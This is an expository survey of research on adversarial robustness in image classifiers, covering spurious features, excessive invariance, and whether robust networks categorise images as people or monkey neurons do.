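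Suppose Y equals a core feature x₁, and a spurious feature x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ in the training data. A linear model then predicts the training data perfectly with any two weights that add up to 1. If all the weight is on x₁, an ℓ2 attack of size ε can shift the prediction by ε. If half is on each feature, the attacker has to divide the perturbation between them, and the worst shift falls to ε√(½² + ½²) ≈ 0.71ε. Splitting the weight doesn't reduce the worst shift from an ℓ∞ attack, which is still ε(½ + ½) = ε.

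The ℓ∞ result changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale. If x₂ = 3x₁, a weight of ⅓ on x₂ alone gives perfect predictions, and the worst ℓ∞ shift falls to ε/3. This is now the most robust of the perfect rules, and it ignores the core feature. If the correlation were reversed in new data, so that x₂ = −3x₁, all its predictions would have the wrong sign.

Adversarial training can favour using a spurious feature even when that feature is the worse predictor. Suppose x₁ has variance 1 and predicts Y perfectly, while the spurious feature x₂ is x₁ plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Ordinary training would use only x₁. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the best rule that uses only x₁ has an adversarial loss of 0.25. Weighting x₁ and x₂ equally raises the mean squared error on clean data from 0 to 0.0025 but reduces the adversarial loss to about 0.16.

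Moayeri and colleagues also numerically solved a version with two core and three spurious features. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the share of squared weight on the spurious features grew with the budget. Under ℓ∞ attacks, it grew only when they gave the spurious features a larger scale. When they then disturbed the correlations between core and spurious features, performance dropped more for models that used all the features than for those restricted to the core ones.

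### Background reliance in robust ImageNet networks

In the linear model, core and spurious features are separate inputs. An object and its background are nearly as separate in photographs, so Moayeri and colleagues used backgrounds as the spurious feature in most of their tests. Their twenty networks were ResNet18s and ResNet50s that other researchers had trained against either ℓ2 attacks with budgets from 0.25 to 5 or ℓ∞ attacks with budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

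Robust networks are less accurate in general. The ResNet50 trained at the largest ℓ2 budget classified 56.1% of ordinary ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 75.8% for the standard one. To account for this difference, Moayeri and colleagues measured each network's accuracy on two other collections as a fraction of its accuracy on ordinary images. ImageNet-C adds damage such as noise and blur to both object and background, which preserves the correlation between them. ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions and places. The ImageNet-C fraction was roughly constant across all the networks, but the ObjectNet fraction was smaller in the robust ones. Liu and colleagues' figures for ResNet-50 fit this pattern. After adversarial training, its ObjectNet accuracy fell from 24% to 14% of its ordinary accuracy.

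Moayeri and colleagues attribute the difference to spurious features. But a network that ignored backgrounds and recognized objects poorly from unusual angles would have the same trouble with ObjectNet.

ImageNet-9 is a better test because it changes only the background. It groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones and pastes each object onto a new background, taken either from another picture of the same class or from a picture chosen at random. Both versions use cut-and-pasted objects, so the difference in accuracy between them, the "background gap", mainly measures how much a model uses the background. Nine of the ten networks trained against ℓ2 attacks had a larger gap than the standard networks, but only five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks did. Switching from same-class to random backgrounds reduced accuracy by a relative 18.9% for the ResNet50 trained at the largest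 ℓ2 budget, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet50.

Results were similar on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training pictures. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's internal features fixed and trained only a new output layer to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They compared accuracy on pictures with matching and mismatched backgrounds. The gap was larger for the robust network than for the standard network with the same architecture in all ten ℓ2 cases and in six of the ten ℓ∞ cases. This test measures how readily the fixed features support a rule based on background. The original ImageNet classifier may use those features differently.

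In another test, Moayeri and colleagues added noise to either the object or its surroundings and compared how much accuracy fell. Networks trained with larger ℓ2 budgets were less sensitive to the object relative to the surroundings. Training against ℓ∞ attacks had this effect in a task with ten classes but not in the original task with a thousand. They suggest that background cues have a smaller scale in the larger task, because a smaller change can make a background fit some other class. That would agree with their theory, but it is a conjecture made after seeing the results.

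The ℓ2 effect also appeared in six other architectures. In a wider version of ResNet50, the background gap was 50% larger after training at the largest ℓ2 budget. But ℓ∞ training sometimes seemed to make the wider networks rely less on backgrounds than standard training did. The linear theory explains why a model might ignore a spurious feature under ℓ∞ attack, but not why ℓ∞ training would improve on standard training.

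### When robust training reduces shortcut reliance

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) offer an explanation for such improvements. They study a classification task with a core feature that always agrees with the label and a spurious feature that usually does. Each feature is a noisy measurement with opposite averages for the two classes, and a feature is more "separable" when these averages are further apart relative to the noise. They train one linear classifier on clean data, use it to attack the data once, train a second classifier on the attacked data, and test both on data without the spurious correlation.

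Suppose the core feature averages 2 for one class and −2 for the other, the spurious feature averages 1 and −1, and both have the same amount of noise. If the two features always agree in the training data, the best linear classifier weights them in proportion to these averages, 2 to 1. An ℓ∞ attack of size 0.5 moves both features towards the opposite class and shrinks the averages to 1.5 and 0.5, so a classifier trained on the attacked data weights them 3 to 1. If the spurious feature had the larger average, training on the attacked data would make the classifier rely more on that feature instead.

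Wang, Pan and Wang find this pattern when the spurious correlation is very strong. In that case, perturbing the data under ℓ∞ reduces reliance on the shortcut if the core feature is more separable and increases it if the spurious feature is. When the correlation is moderate, ℓ∞ perturbations help over a wide range of separabilities. Experiments with full adversarial training matched the calculations, but they also used a linear classifier and two-dimensional synthetic data. The main calculation used a perturbation budget of just 0.01, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The 2026 result qualifies the ℓ∞ part of the earlier work but supports its main point, that the outcome depends on the size of the spurious feature relative to the core one.

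Tests on ordinary photographs support the same conclusion as the tests with pasted backgrounds. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) identified 630 spurious cues across 357 ImageNet classes, such as water for the class "otter". They ranked the pictures in each class by how strongly these cues were present, then compared 89 models' accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked test pictures. All the models were less accurate when the cues were missing, by 10 to 30%. Adversarially trained models were less accurate without the cues than the general trend predicted from their accuracy with them, while CLIP was more accurate than predicted.

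The method may exaggerate this difference, because the researchers found the cues by inspecting the internal features of an adversarially trained ResNet50, and those features might be biased towards cues that robust networks use. The training method mattered less than the data. The gap varied 3.1 times as much between classes as between models, and classes with large gaps in one model tended to have large gaps in the others (average correlation 0.69). Adversarial training seems to modify a reliance on spurious cues that networks of all kinds learn from the same pictures.

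### A shortcut that makes a network harder to attack

The networks discussed so far became robust through adversarial training, which might have changed many things besides their use of spurious features. Moayeri and colleagues also ran an experiment with ordinary training, in which they varied only the shortcut. They raised one colour channel of each CIFAR-10 picture by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, in most pictures red for the first five classes and green for the other five. They trained a ResNet18 on each of several versions of the dataset, ranging from one in which the colour was unrelated to the class to one in which it was usually informative.

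They then attacked the networks on test pictures that kept the colour cue. Networks trained with more informative cues were more accurate under attack. The difference in accuracy between the networks with the most and least informative cues was up to four times as large under attack as on clean pictures. A cue based on brightness also improved accuracy under attack.

This is close to the comparison described earlier as the fairest test of the diagnostic, but the result is the opposite of what the diagnostic predicts. Networks expected to rely more on a shortcut were less vulnerable, so the likelihood ratio for this cue could be below 1. A successful attack would then be evidence that the network does not rely on the shortcut.

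The size of the cue probably explains this. To replace a red shift with a green one, an attacker has to lower one channel and raise another by 0.25 each, or about 64 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. The usual ℓ∞ budget is only 8. Replacing one of Yu and colleagues' faint planted patterns with another takes at most 12 steps. A network that relies on those patterns should be much easier to attack than one that relies on colour, although both rely on a shortcut.

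The test does favour the networks that use the cue, because a reliable colour narrows ten possible classes to five. Attacking the same networks on pictures with randomly chosen colours would separate the effect of learning the shortcut from the help the colour gives at test time. In another experiment, Moayeri and colleagues fine-tuned adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-9 and attacked them on pictures of the same kind. Backgrounds that matched the class raised accuracy compared with random backgrounds, and in nearly all cases they raised it more under attack than on clean pictures. So natural cues can have this effect too, at least while they remain correlated with the class.

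### Excessive invariance

A model can also fail by keeping the same answer when a change to the input alters the correct one, which is the opposite of an ordinary adversarial example. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to networks being too invariant, meaning that they ignore differences that matter for the task.

The researchers demonstrated this with a network whose calculations can be reversed to recover the exact input. Its output has two parts, the class scores and a remainder that plays no role in the classification. They combined the class scores from one ImageNet picture with the remainder from another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second picture but had exactly the same 1,000 class scores as the first. The network's error rate of 29.5% was slightly below that of a ResNet18,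 so its unusual design did not make it an especially poor classifier. A search using gradients produced similar pictures for an ordinary ResNet152.

These pictures can also count as ordinary adversarial examples if one takes the second picture as the starting point, because they look the same as that picture but the network gives a different answer. Jacobsen and colleagues note that the two kinds of failure can involve the same image and differ only in the picture used for comparison.

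"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" (Jacobsen et al., 2019) blames the standard classification loss, which rewards a network for extracting enough information to predict the label but not for using everything relevant. To test this, the researchers added a cue to each MNIST digit that identified its class. In one version, the cue was the position of a single pixel at the left edge. A ResNet made no errors in training, but it misclassified 73.8% of the test images once the pixel was removed. In another version, each digit class had its own background texture, and randomizing the textures raised the error rate to 87.8%, close to the 90% expected from guessing.

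Jacobsen and colleagues also tried a loss that penalizes class information left in the unused remainder. This reduced the reversible network's error rate from 57.1% to 34.7% without the pixel and from 73.7% to 60.0% with random textures, but the network still relied heavily on the planted cues.

A single bright pixel can be a large feature for an ℓ∞ attack, even though it covers little of the picture. If the pixel is white where it would otherwise be black, removing it completely takes the largest possible change to a pixel value. A network that relied only on this pixel could therefore withstand an ℓ∞ budget that would disrupt many of the digit's fainter features.

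#### Robust networks that ignore a changed digit

Robust training can worsen excessive invariance, in which a model's prediction stays the same even though the input has changed enough to alter its correct label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that networks trained to resist norm-bounded attacks made this error more often than undefended networks. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) measured the problem by asking people what the altered images showed.

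Their automated attack takes an MNIST digit and finds a training picture of another digit that is close to it after slight rotation and shifting. It then moves the original towards that picture as far as the budget allows. The researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled a mix of changed and unchanged pictures, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the answers agreed on a new digit. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, the automated attack succeeded on 37% of the pictures and the manual one on 88%.

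Tramèr and colleagues then tested networks on pictures that people had relabelled. The table gives the share for which each network agreed with people.

| Pictures | Ordinary network | Network trained against ℓ∞ attacks of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 99% | 99% |
| A small number of pixels changed | 80% | 56% |
| Every pixel changed by up to 0.3 | 33% | 0% |
| Every pixel changed by up to 0.4 | 51% | 16% |

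The number of pictures is small, since only 21 of 100 automated attacks at a budget of 0.3 changed people's answers. But every robust network tested, including those trained at budgets below 0.1, ignored these changes more often than the undefended network did, and training against larger budgets made the problem worse.

A mathematical guarantee does not prevent the failure. One of the networks came with a proof that, for 87% of the test digits, it would give the original label after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automated examples made within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. On the 50 manual examples, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. People had switched to a new label for 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the manual ones, so its agreement scores match those of a network that hardly ever changes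 its label.

*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) reports the same trade-off in another MNIST network. Adversarial training raised the network's robust accuracy from 0% to 88.9%, but lowered its accuracy on digits that people had altered by hand from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds of example gave 79% robust accuracy and 71% accuracy on the altered digits. The size of the trade-off therefore depends on how the network is trained, although the test used only 100 altered digits and the results varied a good deal during training.

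#### Whether an ignored change indicates a shortcut

Tramèr and colleagues use a toy task to show how a robust model could rely on the wrong feature. A core feature x₁ is either +½ or −½, and its sign determines the correct label. Another feature, x₂, is either +1 or −1. In general it is almost unrelated to the label, but the people who assembled the dataset removed unusual examples, so x₂ agrees with the label about 95% of the time in the remaining data. Removing those examples also made many weak features more predictive.

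A rule that uses only x₂ is right 95% of the time on this dataset, and an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.99 cannot lower its accuracy. The most accurate classifier is nearly always right, but it fails under tiny attacks because it also uses the weak features. In this task, the vulnerable classifier is closer to the intended solution than the robust one, which relies on a shortcut.

The rule that follows the sign of x₁ is also robust at budgets below ½. At a budget of 0.6, an attacker can reverse the sign of x₁, which also changes the correct label. An evaluation that assumed the label was unchanged would give the intended rule a robust accuracy of about 0% and the shortcut 95%. MNIST has at least one real feature like x₂. The number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well and remains predictive under changes of 0.4, but in general it is weak evidence of whether something is an 8.

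A network that ignores a change of digit does not always use such a feature, though. Adversarial training at a budget of 0.4 teaches a network to give the original label everywhere within that distance. A network might learn to compare the whole shape of a digit with typical examples and still label a 3 as a 3 after someone has turned it into a 5. This mistake would come from a badly chosen budget, and the network might still classify digits correctly when an incidental correlation in the data was broken. Excessive invariance shows that the network's rule differs from the intended one near some inputs, but identifying a shortcut requires a further test.

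Correcting the problem requires knowing which changes should matter. When Rauter and colleagues retrained an ordinary network on altered digits labelled by the algorithm that made them, its accuracy on normal digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%, compared with 95.0% when people supplied the labels. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) finds a similar sensitivity in methods that remove shortcuts by training a model to ignore certain edits, such as a new background. In a linear model with noiseless data, wrongly treating a single edit as harmless can make the trained model ignore the core feature.

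Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, supply this information as rules about concepts. They attach small readouts to a trained network to measure whether it detects, for example, an octagon. An attack is then designed to make the network violate a rule such as "if it is not octagonal, it is not a stop sign", and it can succeed even when the network still classifies the image as a stop sign. Retraining on these attacks gave about as much robustness as ordinary adversarial training and was better at removing unwanted associations. This suggests that ordinary adversarial training had left associations in place that an attack using the concept rules could exploit.

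### What resistance to attack can rule out

Low vulnerability does rule out some shortcuts. Suppose one class's cue can be replaced with another's by a change no larger than ε, and no change of that size alters a network's answer on a given image. Then the network cannot be deciding that image by the cue, since replacing the cue would have changed the answer. For the patterns planted by Yu and colleagues, an ε of 12/255 is large enough for this argument, but 8/255 might not be. The conclusion is certain only if the network's robustness has been proved, not just tested with a method such as AutoAttack.

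The argument does not cover cues that take larger changes to alter, such as a ship's surroundings or the metal token on an X-ray. It also does not show that the network responds to the core feature, since a network that gave every image the same answer would never change its answer under attack. Accuracy on clean images rules out that extreme case but not milder ones, as the MNIST networks show.

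Raising the budget to cover the larger cues does not always work, because the same budget may let an attacker change the object. In CIFAR-10, reversing the colour cue takes a change of about 64/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can fool people about what a picture shows, and that changes of 32/255 can turn one class into another. A network robust at 64/255 would have to ignore such changes to the object as well as the change in colour. For ImageNet, they turned an image of a goldfinch into one of a pineapple with a change of ℓ2 length 19, although random noise of the same length is imperceptible.

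A better measure of distance would avoid the conflict if it always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because anyone who had the measure and one labelled picture of each class could classify any new picture correctly by finding the nearest labelled one.

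## Whether robust models categorize images as people do

People can usually tell which changes to a picture alter what it shows, so their judgement comes close to the measure of distance that Tramèr and colleagues proved is hard to construct. Adversarial training uses a norm in place of that judgement and teaches a network to ignore small changes that people would also ignore. Tsipras and colleagues argue that robust networks should therefore resemble human vision more than standard ones do. If they are right, the diagnostic gains some indirect support, because designers often want a classifier to use the properties that people use, and removing its vulnerability would move it towards that goal.

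### Gradients and images that people can recognize

The early evidence was visual. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss at each pixel of a picture, which shows where a small change would most affect the network's answer. The plots looked like noise for standard networks, but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for adversarially trained ones. The researchers also attacked the networks with much larger changes to the pictures than those used in training. The altered pictures looked like noisy copies of the originals for standard networks, but often looked like pictures of another class for robust ones. Tsipras and colleagues showed examples without measuring either effect, and described the gradient experiments as exploratory.

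In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used the same property to generate images. They fitted a normal distribution to the images of a class, drew a random starting image from it, and used PGD to raise a robust ResNet-50's score for that class. They compared the results on ImageNet with those of BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. The robust classifier had the better Inception Score, 259.0 against BigGAN's 233.1. This score is high when another classifier labels the generated images confidently and the labels are varied. The robust classifier did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower. Its distance was 36.0, and BigGAN's was 7.4.

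Santurkar and colleagues explain the difference by noting that their images are essentially adversarial examples. Adversarial examples tend to transfer between models, so these images also produce confident predictions in the classifier used to compute the Inception Score. The high score is therefore weak evidence that the images look real. The robust network was only 45% accurate on ImageNet, so a network can produce recognizable images of a class without being particularly good at classifying real ones.

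The features in such images also don't have to be the intended ones. Santurkar and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish horses from zebras, then used them to turn pictures of one animal into the other. This worked when they trained the classifier against ℓ2 attacks. With ℓ∞ training, they found that a classifier may rely on the background instead of the animal, in which case the method gives no meaningful translation.

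In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues examined what a network's internal representation of a picture preserves. They changed one picture until its representation nearly matched that of an unrelated picture, using the procedure with which Ilyas and colleagues built their robust training set. With a standard network, the changed picture still looked like the original, but with a robust network it came to look like the other picture, even when that picture belonged to a class missing from the training data.

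When Engstrom and colleagues limited how much they could change the first picture's pixels, small changes were enough to match a standard network's description of the second picture. With the robust network, they could not get a close match until the limit was much larger than the perturbations used in training.

Model metamers are images that differ in their pixels but produce the same activations at some stage of a model. If people ignore the same differences as the model, a metamer of a cat picture should still look like a cat to them. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used metamers to compare networks with people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, cite this work as evidence that adversarial training can bring networks closer to human perception. But they also note its finding that how well people recognized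 a model's metamers closely tracked how well other models recognized them. When people could not recognize a metamer, the cause was thus often peculiar to the model used to generate it.

### Why robust gradients look like objects

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, propose an explanation based on the data manifold, the small part of the space of possible images that natural images occupy. Some small changes to a natural image, such as turning a cat's head slightly, produce another image on the manifold, but most, such as adding static, produce one off it.

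Let g be the gradient of a network's output for one class at a given picture. A small change u then alters the output by about g · u. If u is random noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value, the mean squared effect is σ²‖g‖². The part of the noise that points off the manifold has a mean squared effect of σ²‖g_off‖², where g_off is the part of the gradient that points off the manifold. Dividing one by the other gives

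effect of off-manifold noise / effect of all noise = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

The left side is low when the network is relatively robust off the manifold. The right side is low when the gradient lies mostly along the manifold, so that following the gradient changes a picture in ways that occur in natural images. The two properties are therefore the same for small noise.

Adversarial training penalizes sensitivity in every direction, so it is not obvious why it produces this pattern. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that a network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart, but can lose sensitivity off the manifold without becoming less accurate on real pictures.

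Their experiments with ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. As they strengthened the robust training, the networks became less sensitive to changes off the manifold, while sensitivity to changes along it stayed roughly constant. With still stronger training, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. They also compared each network's gradients with the direction in which a diffusion model would change an image to make it more typical of the data. The two were most similar at an intermediate level of robustness. A program based on another neural network measured this similarity, so the result is not direct evidence of what people would recognize.

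The explanation does not separate core features from spurious ones. Srinivas and colleagues divide a picture into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which is statistically independent of it. In one test, they added the letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distractor. Compared with a standard network, a robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter relative to noise on the digit. But if each digit class had been paired with its own letter, the letters would have been part of the signal. Spurious features carry information about the label, so they count as signal too. A robust network's gradient could therefore highlight the water around a ship as clearly as the ship, and a person would recognize both.

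### Steering people's answers

A stronger test is to change pictures using a network's gradients and see whether people's answers change too. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) ran this test on 119 people. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or insect. The researchers changed the pictures using four ResNet50 networks, one with ordinary training and three trained against ℓ2 attacks with budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

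They focused on changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 30, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Random noise of this length does not stop people from recognizing objects, and two different ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart. A change of length 30, spread evenly over the picture, would shift each pixel value by about 20 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. This is much larger than the perturbations in most attacks on standard networks.

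Gaziv and colleagues used the network trained at a budget of 3 to push pictures away from their original category, and about 90% of people's answers no longer matched that category. Changes of the same size from the standard network had very little effect. When the researchers used the robust network to steer people towards a particular category, people chose that target 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Blending in part of a real picture from the target category, within the same limit, had no effect. On pictures collected from the internet and social media, steering led people to choose the target 55% of the time.

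The change to these images also alters what people see, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. The experiment shows that the directions in which a robust network is most sensitive contain features that matter to people, which is not true of the standard network. The match was incomplete, since people typically needed a change about twice as large as a second robust network did to be disrupted by the same amount. More robustness was not always better. The network trained at a budget of 10 disrupted people's answers less efficiently than the one trained at 3. Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks were significantly worse at steering people than those trained against ℓ2 attacks.

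An attack on a network can also make people see the target category even if the network categorizes images differently than they do. Suppose people see a dog when the strengths of two features, snout and ears, add up to more than 1. The network gives snout twice the weight of ears and outputs "dog" when the weighted total is more than 1.5. Starting from a picture with neither feature, the attack adds twice as much snout as ears. After it adds 1 of snout and 0.5 of ears, both the network and people classify the picture as a dog. But the network also outputs "dog" for a picture with 0.7 of snout and 0.2 of ears, in which people don't see a dog. Finding such disagreements requires a search designed for that purpose.

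### Controlling neurons in the visual cortex

Researchers have run a similar test on neurons in monkeys. They show a monkey natural pictures, record how a neuron responds, and fit a model that predicts the response from a network's internal activations. They then use the network's gradients to make new pictures that should raise or lower the response by chosen amounts.

*Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust one, using recordings from areas of the macaque inferotemporal cortex that respond to faces. After being fitted on 800 natural pictures, the two networks predicted responses to other natural pictures about equally well. For each of the five most reliable recording sites, the researchers then took ten pictures and used the networks to make eleven versions of each,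 ranging from a low predicted response to a high one. In the first monkey, the average correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.855 for the robust network's images and 0.470 for the standard network's. In the second, the figures were 0.711 and 0.308.

Prince and colleagues also made images for which one network predicted a strong response and the other a weak one. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the recorded responses. The researchers thought the robust network's images emphasized coherent face contours, while the standard network's emphasized local textures such as hair and fur.

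Wang (2025, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*) describes a larger version of the experiment, with five macaques and ten networks. Most networks predicted responses to natural pictures about equally well, but adversarially trained ResNets and vision transformers consistently gave better control. Wang concludes that networks that predict equally well can rely on different and sometimes spurious features.

The same group later suggested another possibility in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026). Fine, high-frequency patterns vary little in natural pictures, so a model can give such a pattern the wrong weight with almost no effect on its predictions.

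Suppose a neuron's response equals a feature x₁, which has a standard deviation of 1 in natural pictures. The fitted model predicts x₁ + 3x₂, where x₂ is an unrelated fine pattern with a standard deviation of 0.01. Because x₂ varies so little, the predictions correlate with the true responses at more than 0.999 on natural pictures. But the smallest change that raises the prediction by a given amount increases x₂ three times as much as x₁. A change of length 1 in this direction raises the prediction by √10 ≈ 3.16 and the neuron's actual response by only 1/√10 ≈ 0.32, a tenth as much.

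This model uses the right feature for nearly all of its correct predictions but is still easy to attack through the wrong one, which resembles Goh's mixture of a useful feature and useless noise. This explanation also gains support from the finding that some networks whose own images failed to control neurons could still predict which images from other networks would succeed. Those networks must have captured much of what the neurons respond to. However, the theory concerns the weights that researchers fit to a network's activations, and the classifier's own weights might behave differently.

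Other comparisons with the brain give conflicting results on whether robust networks are closer to it, partly because they measure different things. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports that imperceptible changes to an image could drastically shift the neural responses that standard models predicted, while shuffled noise of the same size had little effect. Models built on robust networks were considerably more stable. This test measures local sensitivity, which adversarial training also targets.

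*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) uses a broader measure, based on how closely two systems' evidence for each decision agrees, image by image. Nine adversarially trained ImageNet networks had an average correlation of 0.27 with recordings from the macaque visual cortex, slightly lower than standard networks had. Robust networks with different architectures but similar training procedures correlated with each other at 0.69. They had apparently converged on a common solution that differed from both the standard networks' and the monkeys'.

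### Robustness and similarity across 118 models

Most of these experiments compare a few networks that differ in whether they had adversarial training. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) asked in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* whether networks in general are more robust when they are more like human or animal vision. They used Brain-Score, a public collection of tests that compare vision models with biological vision. After removing models that no longer loaded, did not fit the ImageNet task or could not run under AutoAttack, they had 118 models with scores on 106 benchmarks.

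The benchmarks fall into three groups. Neural benchmarks compare a model's activations with recordings from the primate visual cortex, and behavioural benchmarks compare its answers with people's. "Engineering" benchmarks measure performance on tasks such as recognizing distorted or unusual pictures. Hoak and colleagues averaged each model's scores within each group and compared these averages with the model's accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. They chose small budgets so that accuracy would differ between models instead of falling to zero for all of them.

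| Group of benchmarks | Most variance in robust accuracy explained | Budgets with a significant correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Neural | 13% | All three |
| Behavioural | 7.1% | The smallest only |
| Engineering | 27% | The two smallest |

Explaining 13% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36, so knowing how well a model matches neural recordings only slightly improves a guess about its robustness. The behavioural results are worse for the idea that robust models see as people do, because many individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robust accuracy at the two larger budgets.

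A few benchmarks predicted robustness much better, including several that test whether a model prefers shape to texture. These use cue-conflict pictures, which combine the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin, so the model's answer shows which cue it followed. Hoak and colleagues sometimes describe robustness as linked to selectivity for texture, but the cue-conflict benchmarks they name give higher scores for following shape. Scores on these benchmarks correlated positively with robust accuracy, so models with a stronger preference for shape tended to be more robust. Two neural benchmarks also predicted robustness well, but they measure how closely a model matches responses to natural-looking textures in early visual areas, which is not the same as preferring texture when classifying.

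The link with shape agrees with what Prince and colleagues and Wang saw in the images from robust networks. It is also plausible because a small perturbation can alter fine texture more easily than an object's outline. Vulnerability may therefore help show whether a model relies on texture as a shortcut. But the 118 models differ in architecture, data and training, so the correlation does not show that using shape makes a model robust. Hoak and colleagues also picked out these benchmarks after calculating correlations for all 106, which tends to exaggerate the strongest correlations.

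Human categorization may also be hard for any classifier to match. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared the errors that people and models make on distorted pictures. Vision-language models made the most consistently human-like errors, but no model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other.

### Images on which robust models disagree

Reznik and colleagues looked directly for images that robust networks classify differently from people. They showed people controversial stimuli, which are images optimized so that two models confidently give different answers. Because the models' answers differ, at least one must be different from the person's answer.

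In an earlier study of this kind, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) optimized pixels directly for pairs of models trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When only one model was robust, people tended to agree with it. When both were robust, people often could not recognize anything in the image. Such images, like the noise that standard networks confidently classify, show that the models differ from people but show little about how the models distinguish cats from dogs.

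#### How the researchers made the images

Reznik and colleagues searched only among images that BigGAN can generate, so that the images would have recognizable content. BigGAN turns 128 random numbers and a class label into a picture. The researchers varied those numbers and the balance between two class labels, 130 numbers in all.

For each image, they picked two networks, f and h, and gave each a different target class, A and B. The search then minimized

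−log f(A | x) − log h(B | x)

where f(A | x) is the probability that f gives to class A for image x, and h(B | x) is the probability that h gives to class B. The sum approaches zero only when each network is nearly certain of its own target. The search method, CMA-ES, tries 22 candidates at a time and shifts towards the better ones, for up to 500 rounds. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot mislead it.

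The four networks were among the most robust available for ImageNet, and all had been trained against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255. Reznik and colleagues used all six pairs of networks and eight classes, including golden retriever, lion, container ship and race car. There are 56 ways to assign a different class to each network in a pair. For each pair and assignment, they ran the search eight times, with extra runs where needed, and kept the three images on which the networks disagreed most confidently. This gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images.

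Sixty people remained after the researchers excluded four for careless responses. Each judged 168 of the images, and every image received ten judgements. Participants chose between the two target classes and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They did not know that the two labels came from disagreeing models.

#### Agreement with people

Reznik and colleagues measured how often each network agreed with individual people on the 504 images made to target it. The table also gives each network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures and under AutoAttack at 4/255. The last column is a score from −1 to 1 that gives more weight to confident answers.

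| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Agreement with people | Confidence-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 51.3% | 0.10 |
| ViT-B | 74.7% | 49.7% | 48.6% | 0.02 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 50.8% | 0.15 |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 49.3% | 0.07 |

Guessing would match a person's answer 50% of the time. The majority choice of the other nine participants who saw an image was a much better predictor than the networks, matching a person's answer 85.0 to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on the clearest cases. On images that all ten people classified the same way, the networks agreed with them 45.3 to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the networks agreed with them 48.0 to 52.6% of the time, while the other participants' majority choice did so at least 92.6% of the time.

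The confidence-weighted score was slightly but significantly above zero for the two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L. This suggests that the networks assigned higher confidence to answers that people agreed with.

#### What the design forced and what it left open

Under this design, the average agreement across the four networks must be about 50%, however good or bad the networks are. Each image has only two possible answers, and the two networks it targets give opposite ones, so every human response agrees with exactly one of them.

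A network that classified the images as people do would have won most of its contests, and the others would have scored lower, so the design did not force every network to score near 50%. Reznik and colleagues confirmed this with a simulation. They replaced people's answers with random answers based on one network's predictions, varied enough to match how much people actually disagreed with each other. They then repeated the analysis, using each of the four networks in turn. The chosen network agreed with the simulated people on 85.5 to 87.9% of its own targeted images. No network stood out in this way in the real data.

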